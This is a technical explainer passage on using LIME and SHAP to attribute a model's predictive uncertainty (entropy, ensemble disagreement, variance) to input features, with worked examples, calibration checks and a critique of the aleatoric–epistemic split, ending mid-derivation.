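# Attributing predictive uncertainty to input features with LIME and SHAP

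## Background: predictive uncertainty, LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Both produce a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature (such as a word, an image patch or a table column) a number for its contribution to the output. The output is usually a prediction, but it can also be a measure of the model's uncertainty, in which case the result is an uncertainty attribution.

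Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, trained the language model RoBERTa to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One review, of an old John Wayne western, begins "Not the best of the Lone Star series" but goes on to praise the pace and the performances. The model labelled it positive with a probability of only 0.51, so the prediction was very uncertain. When the researchers deleted the two words that counted most against the positive label, according to their attribution method, the probability rose to 0.86. In another review labelled positive, the corresponding words were "dreadful" and "hard", and deleting them raised the probability from 0.69 to 0.93.

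### Predictive uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is a number that measures how uncertain a model's output is for a single input. It differs from average accuracy. RoBERTa labelled about 93% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, but that figure is little help in judging how uncertain its output is for the western. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable her own test result is, not how reliable the test is on average.

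Here, LIME and SHAP explain an uncertainty score. A common choice is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and equals zero when one outcome is certain. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) gives the entropy of a fair coin as about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and that of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 as about 0.06.

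Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but looking up the word would remove only the uncertainty about its meaning. A film review that praises and criticizes equally would be a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and one full of slang missing from the training data would be a case of epistemic uncertainty.

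The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the model has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second. Adding the second feature removes uncertainty that no amount of data on the first could remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, accepts the same exception. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of features. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the machine-learning literature also uses each term with several incompatible meanings, so anyone who attributes "epistemic uncertainty" to a word needs to say which quantity they computed.

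A single probability cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so researchers often use an ensemble. This is a set of versions of a model, either trained separately or made by dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network on each run. Suppose ten versions of a sentiment model read a review. If all ten return a probability of 0.50, the review itself seems ambiguous, and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If five return 0.95 and five return 0.05, the average is still 0.50, but the individual predictions are confident and conflict with each other. This disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, note that the trees of a random forest can also serve as the versions, so anyone who already has a forest doesn't need to train more models.

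### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain models too complex for people to read directly. Such a model may still be roughly linear close to one input, so LIME approximates it there with a linear model, which people can read.

1. LIME rewrites the input as a row of ones, one for each word present. For an image, each entry stands for a super-pixel, a patch of adjoining pixels of similar colour.
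2. It makes altered copies. For each copy it picks at random how many pieces to keep and then which ones. A dropped word disappears, and a dropped super-pixel turns grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, for instance the probability of "positive". These outputs are the labels for the next steps, so nobody has to know the true answer for any copy.
4. It weights each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original $x$, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a small $\sigma$ only copies that lack very little have any say.
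5. It fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs of the original model $f$ by making the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ small, where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for copy $z$. To keep the explanation short, it allows at most $K$ words: a Lasso regression, which pushes weak coefficients to zero, selects them, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.2 on "good" means that, among texts close to this review, keeping the word adds about 0.2 to the probability.

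Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no linear fit will be faithful if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, and that the pieces used in the explanation may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, a list of present and absent image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

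LIME needs only a function that takes an input and returns a number, so it can explain an uncertainty score without access to the model's internals.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a joint payoff, and someone has to divide it according to what each contributed. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. In machine learning the features are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the output that a subset $S$ of known features is worth. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

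$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all $d$ features are added in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders.

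Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the attribution for a sum of outputs is the sum of the attributions. It follows that the attribution for the average prediction of ten models is the average of the ten attributions.

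Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A model gives a sickness score of 0 to a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 to a patient with one of them, and 2 to a patient with both. For the patient with both, the symptoms can be added in two orders. Adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, a change of +5. Adding it after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. Fever's value is the average of the two changes, +1. Cough gets +1 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

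LIME can give a different answer from the same four outputs. With equal weight on all four combinations and no limit on the number of features, the linear fit has a coefficient of +1 for each symptom and an intercept of 2, so it predicts a score of 4 for the patient, while the model's output was 2. As the kernel narrows, the combination with neither symptom drops out of the fit and both coefficients approach −3. The sign of the explanation therefore depends on the kernel width $\sigma$. Neither sign is a mistake, and the negative one reflects the fact that removing just one of this patient's symptoms raises the score.

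The axioms determine how to divide the output, but not what it means for a feature to be absent. Whatever replaces an absent feature is called the baseline, and the attributions depend on it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all the credit and $x_1$ none. In SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, so it averages over the possible values of the missing features.

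Computing the exact sum requires evaluating $v$ for every subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets. SHAP is therefore a family of methods, and the three best known reduce the computation in different ways.

KernelSHAP works with any model. It runs the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but replaces the distance kernel with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

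where $|z'|$ is the number of features that a copy keeps. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has weight 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has weight 0.0014. The empty copy and the full copy have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both. In the sickness example this fixes the intercept at 0 and both coefficients at +1. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all copies returns the Shapley values. In practice the software samples a small share of the copies, so its answer is an estimate. It also usually fills in missing features without regard to the ones that remain, as if the features were independent.

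TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a chosen value function, but only for decision trees and ensembles of them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents the algorithm, which works down each tree and tracks the proportion of feature subsets that would reach each leaf. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, its running time grows with $TLD^2$, compared with $TLd\,2^d$ for the direct calculation. TreeSHAP offers two value functions. One weights each branch by the share of training data that went down it, and the other draws missing values from a reference dataset. Sarpong and Commey point out that the results differ when features are correlated.

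DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the features. DeepSHAP is fast, but to do so it treats the features as independent and the network as linear.

### Why explaining the prediction does not explain the uncertainty

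An ordinary attribution of a prediction can miss a feature that affects its uncertainty, as Watson and colleagues show with an example. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome $Y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, regardless of $Z$. Adding $Z$ to any subset of features leaves the prediction unchanged, so $Z$ is a null player and its Shapley value is zero, even though it determines the standard deviation of $Y$.

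At $X = 0.7$, for example, the prediction is 0.7. About 95% of outcomes fall between 0.5 and 0.9 if $Z = 0.1$, and between about −1.1 and 2.5 if $Z = 0.9$. The average prediction is 0.5, so $X$'s attribution for the prediction is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and $Z$'s is zero in both cases. If we apply the same method to the same data but explain the standard deviation instead, $Z$'s attribution at $Z = 0.9$ is 0.4 and $X$'s is zero.

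The same thing happens in real data. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes, whereas LIME and SHAP remove features. One of their models predicted the decay of a compressor in a ship's gas turbine. Inlet air temperature and pressure had little effect on the prediction but a large effect on epistemic uncertainty. Both features were constant throughout the dataset, so the model had learned nothing about the effect of other values, and any departure from the constants greatly increased its uncertainty. An engineer who read only the prediction's attribution would have dismissed both sensors as unimportant.

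For a classifier with two labels, the two tasks are more closely related because the probability of one label determines the entropy. Chen and colleagues relied on this link. They first calibrated their models, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match how often the models were right. Then they treated a low probability for the predicted label as a sign of uncertainty, and explained it by the words that counted against that label. This explanation leaves out words that support the label, which can also contribute to the uncertainty. Suppose that deleting "good" from the western's review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.10. The method would list "good" as support for the label, even though deleting it would make the model much more certain, reducing the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. The model is uncertain about the review because "good" and "not the best" support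 opposite labels.

Work on attributing uncertainty itself to input features dates from 2017. In August, Phillips, Chang and Friedler applied LIME to a classifier's certainty in *Interpretable Active Learning*, to show experts why a system had selected particular examples for labelling. The study by Depeweg and colleagues followed in December. Watson and colleagues adapted Shapley values to entropy in 2023.

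### Uncertainty about the explanation

A separate line of research uses nearly the same vocabulary to study how far the numbers in an explanation can be trusted. LIME and KernelSHAP both use a random sample of altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) names three sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation: the sampling, the choice of settings such as the number of copies, and variation in how credible the explanations are across data points.

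*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to measure the uncertainty in LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods return a credible interval for each coefficient of the linear fit, a range that contains the coefficient with, say, 95% probability. In a test of BayesLIME on one case from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals from 100 altered copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies the intervals were narrower, and the feature "Female" stood out. By the paper's formula, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies.

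Generating more altered versions of the review of the western shrinks BayesLIME's intervals towards zero, but the model's probability for the review stays at 0.51. Conversely, a model can give a label 99% probability while a LIME run with too few samples leaves the features' contributions uncertain. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in plots. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes EAGLE, a method with the same aim as BayesLIME, and shows it on a spam filter. The colour of each word gives its contribution to the verdict "spam", and the thickness of its border gives the width of a 90% credible interval. A thick border means that the word's contribution is hard to estimate, not that the word made the filter less certain of its verdict.

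An ensemble is one setting where explanations of the predictions can also explain the uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) uses a method that explains each member's prediction separately and takes the variance of a feature's attribution across members as that feature's share of the uncertainty. This is legitimate if the attributions are linear in the prediction and add up to it, because any disagreement between the members' predictions must then appear in their attributions. It fails for LIME and for versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling, because their attributions vary from run to run even when the model is the same, so the variance mixes that noise with the disagreement between members.

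## Choosing the uncertainty score to explain

LIME and SHAP explain one number at a time, so using them to explain a model's uncertainty requires choosing a single uncertainty score. The choice affects the explanation because, for the same model and review, a word can account for all of one score and none of another.

### The scores and what they need

In the formulas below, an ensemble has $M$ members, $p_{m,c}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to label $c$, and $\bar p_c$ is the average of that probability over the members. With a single model, $\bar p$ is the model's output. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. The scores in this section suit fixed labels and numerical outcomes, but generated text needs different ones because many wordings can express the same answer.

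| Score | Formula | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | $1-\max_c \bar p_c$ | Class probabilities | How likely is the predicted label to be wrong, if the probabilities are right? |
| Predictive entropy (total) | $H(\bar p)$ | Class probabilities | How widely does the probability spread over all the labels? |
| Aleatoric part of the entropy | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ | An ensemble | How uncertain are the members, on average? |
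| Epistemic part of the entropy | $H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ | An ensemble | How much do the members disagree? |
| Ensemble variance | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,c}-\bar p_c)^2$ | An ensemble and a chosen label | How much do the members disagree about this label? |
| Predicted variance | $\sigma^2(x)$ | A regression model trained to output a variance | How widely do outcomes scatter around the prediction for this input? |
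| Prediction-interval width | $U(x)-L(x)$ | A method that gives an upper limit $U$ and a lower limit $L$ | How wide a range should contain the outcome, say, 90% of the time? |

One minus the top probability ignores how the other labels share the remaining probability. It is 0.4 for both (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), whereas the entropy is 0.67 nats for the first and 0.95 nats for the second. Someone who only has to accept or reject the top label can use the simpler score, but a doctor who has to plan for every diagnosis on a list would learn more from the entropy.

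The simpler score also needs care when LIME or SHAP removes words, because the top label can change. In the earlier example, deleting "good" from the review of the western lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.10. The top label became "negative", with a probability of 0.90, so the score fell from 0.49 to 0.10. If we had kept the label fixed and used one minus the probability of "positive", the score would have risen from 0.49 to 0.90. However, explaining this fixed-label score adds nothing to an ordinary explanation of the prediction, because by linearity its Shapley values are those for the probability of "positive" with the signs reversed.

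Total entropy is high both for ambiguous inputs and for unfamiliar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that this causes a problem in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. If the system chooses by total entropy, people spend part of their effort labelling noisy examples that it can't learn from. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that averaging the ensemble members' raw scores before converting them to probabilities gives a different confidence than averaging the probabilities, so anyone reporting an entropy attribution should state which average they used.

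For numerical outcomes, a network can output both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. With an ensemble of such networks, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Three members that predict means of 10, 12 and 14 with variances of 1, 1 and 4 have an aleatoric variance of 2 and an epistemic variance of 2.67. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that this split can miss some disagreement. Suppose one member predicts an outcome close to either −1 or +1, both equally likely, and another predicts a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. Both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is zero, although the predictions are very different. A split based on entropy would detect the difference.

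Interval width can be computed for almost any regression model. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, refit the model on many random resamples of the training data and record how far each refit's prediction for the new input lies from the average. They add an estimate of the remaining error, taken from the residuals, and compute the interval from the quantiles of the sums. The error estimate does not depend on the input, so the width varies only because the refits disagree more about some inputs than others. In the earlier example where $Z$ sets the standard deviation of $Y$, this width would reflect $Z$ only to the extent that noisy data made the refits less stable. A predicted variance would be a better score to explain there, as would the width of an interval from quantile regression, which estimates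 the upper and lower limits directly.

### Splitting the entropy of three predictions

Suppose that three sentiment models read a review and give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being positive.

1. The average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats.
2. The members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325. Their average, 0.448, is the aleatoric part.
3. The difference, 0.693 − 0.448 = 0.245, is the epistemic part. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the label and the choice of member.

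If all three models had returned 0.5, the total would still be 0.693, but the aleatoric part would also be 0.693 and the epistemic part would be 0.

Now suppose that these two cases differ by a single slang word. The models return 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with the word, and all return 0.5 without it. The word adds 0.245 to the epistemic part, subtracts 0.245 from the aleatoric part and leaves the total unchanged. Someone who explained only the total entropy would conclude that the word had no effect on the models' uncertainty. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's values for the two parts always add up to its value for the total, and opposite effects can cancel out.

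The models in this example also disagree about whether the review is ambiguous, since two are fairly confident and one is not. *JUCAL* describes such cases as epistemic uncertainty about the size of the aleatoric uncertainty.

Using variance instead of entropy changes how the uncertainty in the same three predictions is split. The formula in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the label "positive". The aleatoric part is the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$, which is 0.143, and the epistemic part, or disagreement, is the ensemble variance, 0.107. Disagreement is therefore 43% of the total by variance, compared with 35% by entropy.

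### The dispute over the split

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is about whether the two parts measure what their names suggest.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares two states of knowledge about an input with two possible labels. In the first, the learner knows nothing and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. In the second, the learner knows that the probability is either 0 or 1, but not which. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first learner and 1.00 bit, the maximum, for the second, who knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

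They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, however noisy the data. In their experiments, they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, evidently because it included some epistemic uncertainty.

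Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data removes. In his example, all the training data come from one region, where every label is an independent coin toss. In a second region, a single hidden coin toss determines all the labels. For an input in the second region, the mutual information stays at 0.693 nats no matter how much data the model gets from the first, but one label from the second would reduce it to zero. Attributing epistemic uncertainty to a feature is therefore not a reason to collect more data of the same kind, because the model may need data from somewhere else.

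Young also showed that disagreement in an ensemble can reflect how its members were trained. In some settings, training leads the members to the same answer, so their disagreement falls to zero even though the true epistemic uncertainty does not. When networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement can instead depend on the scale the developer chose for their random initial weights.

Small ensembles add a further difficulty. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed that for an ensemble of $N$ members, some values of the epistemic part are impossible when the aleatoric part is below $\log(2)/N$. For five members, this threshold is 0.139 nats. Below it, the two parts cannot vary independently, so neither can their attributions. The usual formula also underestimates epistemic uncertainty on average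 when there are few members. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a jackknife correction, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn. Applied to the three predictions above, the correction raises the epistemic part from 0.245 to 0.355 and the total to 0.803. That total exceeds 0.693, the maximum entropy for two labels, so three members are too few for the correction to work properly.

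Researchers still use the split. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but keeps it because it has worked well for active learning and for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (October 2026) uses the same formulas. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) questions the distinction itself, arguing that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports a reply by Sale and colleagues (2026), who hold that the distinction is sound and that the failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks.

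The critics have proposed several replacements. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each label, which suits an explanation of why a model is uncertain about one particular diagnosis. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) compares the members with each other instead of with their average. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over all pairs of members. For the three predictions above, this gives 0.586. The measure has no upper limit, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single near-zero probability can dominate it. This is a particular risk for LIME, because one altered copy that produces such a probability could distort the whole fit. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded version that uses the Jensen–Shannon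 divergence.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision that the prediction will inform and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictive distribution. Squared error gives variance, logarithmic loss gives entropy, and a fixed penalty of 1 for every wrong label gives one minus the top probability.

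The decision that the explanation will inform seems the best guide for choosing a target, and using it doesn't require settling the dispute first. A hospital deciding which scans to send to a second reader could explain one minus the top probability. A team deciding which examples to label could explain the disagreement between ensemble members. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to explain a prediction at all. They withhold the explanation when this uncertainty is high, because the model has seen too little data nearby for an explanation to be of much use. Whatever the decision, a report on the mutual information should call it disagreement between members and say how many members there were and how they were trained.

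### Checks before explaining the score

LIME and SHAP can attribute any numerical score to input features, whether or not the score is related to the model's errors. Alamri and colleagues' formula for a model's expected loss contains the ensemble members' average entropy, their disagreement, and the gap between the model and reality. The model's outputs determine the entropy and the disagreement, but measuring the gap requires the true outcomes. Checking whether a score is worth explaining therefore requires labelled data, which should not have been used for training or calibration.

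**Calibration.** For a classifier, sort the held-out predictions into bins by their top probability, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b \bigr\rvert.$$

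If 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average probability of 0.90 but only 150 of them are right, the gap is 0.15 and the bin adds 0.03 to the total. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the result is sensitive to bin size. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, doesn't use bins. For an ensemble, the averaged probabilities are the ones to test. Prediction intervals can be tested by counting how many outcomes fall inside them. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside 90% intervals. Counting separately for narrow and wide intervals helps, because the overall figure can be correct even when narrow intervals miss too often.

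If the gaps are large, the model needs recalibrating on separate data and retesting before any attribution, because recalibration changes the score. If the remaining gaps are still large enough to affect the decision, attribution should not go ahead, because its units would be misleading. Good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data, so the test set should resemble the inputs to be explained.

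**Error detection.** A useful uncertainty score must also be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose 70% of reviews are positive and a model gives every review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty score is the same for every review, so LIME and SHAP have no variation to attribute to the input features.

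To measure this, one can mark each held-out prediction as right or wrong and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to errors has an AUROC of 0.5. Even a good score will have an AUROC below 1, since the model will often be right by luck on ambiguous reviews. A risk–coverage curve is a more practical way to check the score, because it shows whether the error rate among the remaining predictions falls as the most uncertain ones are discarded. For regression, the corresponding check is whether inputs with higher scores have larger absolute errors.

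The analysis should stop if the AUROC is not clearly above 0.5, given the size of the test set, or if discarding uncertain predictions does not reduce the error rate. An attribution might still accurately describe what drives the score, but the score would not indicate when to doubt the model. Even a score that passes both checks can be low for some confident errors.

A score meant to measure unfamiliarity also needs testing on unfamiliar inputs. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers without three of the classes in each dataset, then measured how well each part of the entropy separated the missing classes from the rest. The aleatoric part often did this better than the epistemic part, even though the epistemic part is the one expected to detect unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic part also shrank to about 20% of the total entropy in the largest models. Anyone who finds the same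 pattern has no good reason to present the epistemic attribution as an explanation of why an input is unfamiliar to the model.

Young's results suggest another test for ensembles, training a second ensemble with different random seeds and, if possible, a different scale of starting weights. If ranking the held-out inputs by disagreement among members gives very different orders for the two ensembles, the score depends too much on the training procedure to be worth explaining.

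## Applying LIME to an uncertainty score

Once an uncertainty score has passed these checks, LIME can explain it without any change to the algorithm. The main difficulty is that uncertainty often peaks at the input being explained, and LIME's linear model fits a peak poorly.

### The procedure

1. Write a function that takes a batch of inputs and returns one uncertainty score for each. If an ensemble comes from dropout, use the same random dropout patterns for every copy. Otherwise two identical copies can get different scores, and LIME will fit that noise. Schiller and colleagues list dropout, along with LIME's own sampling, among the causes of unstable uncertainty attributions.

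2. Run LIME in regression mode, which treats the output as an ordinary number. According to the documentation of the LIME Python package, only the explainer for tables has this mode. The text and image explainers expect a column of probabilities for each label. A workaround is to return two columns with the score in the second, and to request the explanation for that column. The charts will then present the score as a probability, so they need new labels.

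3. Choose the kernel width $\sigma$. The defaults are 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns for tables, 25 for text and 0.25 for images. (The text value is larger because the package multiplies text distances by 100.) The default for tables is very wide. The package sorts each numerical column into four bins and counts how many columns of a copy have left the original's bin. By Ribeiro and colleagues' kernel formula, a copy that differs in every column still has a weight of $\exp(-1/0.75^2) \approx 0.17$, compared with 1 for the original. The package also draws numerical values from around the average of the training data unless the user tells it to sample around the input.

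4. Choose the number of copies. The default is 5,000 for tables and text and 1,000 for images.

5. Choose the number of features $K$. The default is ten for tables and text. A small $K$ is easier to read, but a missing feature may have been only just below the cut-off.

6. Check the fit. The package returns a weighted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the copies' scores that the linear model reproduces, and the linear model's own estimate for the original input. If $R^2$ is low or the estimate is far from the actual score, the weights are a poor description of the score near this input.

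7. Repeat the run with, say, 20 random seeds, and report the average and spread of each weight. Fixing a single seed makes the result reproducible but hides how much it depends on the sample.

### Explaining why a system wants a label

In their study of active learning, Phillips and colleagues explained a classifier's certainty, so a positive weight means the feature made the classifier more certain. They fitted the local model by ridge regression, which shrinks large weights, and split each numerical column into at most eight bins.

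All their classifiers had two labels. They point out that with two labels, choosing examples by lowest top probability, smallest gap between the two labels' probabilities or highest entropy always gives the same selection. The LIME weights can still differ, because the three scores change at different rates as the probability changes.

The first test used four clusters of artificial points, centred at (−3, −3), (3, −3), (3, 3) and (−3, 3). The lower two clusters had one label and the upper two had the other. The 50 labelled points came only from the lower-left and upper-right clusters, so a logistic regression trained on them could not learn that only the vertical position mattered. For a point at (0, 5), LIME gave two conditions, $x_1$ between −2.44 and 1.42 and $x_2$ above 3.70, each with a weight of 7.09% towards certainty. The caption describes the model as 95% uncertain about this point,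 but 95% is probably the certainty, because both weights are towards certainty and the point is well to one side of a diagonal boundary. To avoid such mix-ups, a chart should state whether positive weights mean more uncertainty or less.

The second test used ProPublica's records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A logistic regression trained on 400 of them predicted whether each person would be rearrested within two years. For one 34-year-old man with 21 prior offences, the model's certainty was 0.88. With $K = 2$, LIME gave a weight of 0.3 to having more than 20 prior offences and −0.04 to being male. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the long record was the main reason for the model's certainty and that being male slightly reduced it, perhaps because rearrest varies more among men.

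The third test used 6,114 chemical reactions with 274 attributes each, and the model predicted whether a reaction would produce crystals. One uncertain prediction was for a reaction that combined a vanadium compound, selenium dioxide and an organic molecule at 110 °C for 24 hours, followed by slow cooling. LIME listed six conditions, including slow cooling and a small organic molecule. Phillips and colleagues attributed the uncertainty to a conflict between these two conditions, which favour success, and lopsided amounts of the inorganic ingredients, which usually lead to failure. The explanation is plausible, but part of it came from the researchers' knowledge of chemistry, since none of the six conditions is a ratio of ingredients. Two of the six were also nearly the same, because they were the arithmetic and geometric means of the same electronegativity values (how strongly atoms attract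 electrons).

Phillips and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model was less certain about some groups than others. They called a prediction "certain" if its certainty was at or above the median, and defined the uncertainty bias of a group $r$ as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{in } r)}{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{not in } r)}.$$

If 40% of predictions for one group are certain, compared with 60% for everyone else, the group's uncertainty bias is 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.33. A value of zero means the two percentages are equal, and a negative value means that predictions for the group are certain more often than predictions for everyone else.

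In the arrest data, the model was less often certain about Black people, and a considerable bias remained after active learning added 2,000 labels. The researchers then tried 150 random starting sets of 400 people. Groups with a higher bias at the start tended to have a higher bias 1,500 labels later. Phillips and colleagues advise correcting the starting set before active learning begins, but the starting bias accounted for only 12% to 26% of the variation in final bias within each racial group. Some of the remaining gap could be aleatoric, if the available features predict rearrest less well for one group.

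The researchers also grouped people by their LIME explanations and found that uncertainty bias fell in five of the six groups they tracked. They took this as support for the explanations, but the support is weak because labelling the most uncertain examples should reduce uncertainty in heavily sampled groups no matter how the groups are formed.

### Blank explanations at the decision boundary

LIME can return almost nothing for the inputs about which a model is least certain. A logistic model shows why. It adds up its features into a logit $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and converts this into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The entropy is $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

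$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_j} = -z\,p(1-p)\,w_j.$$
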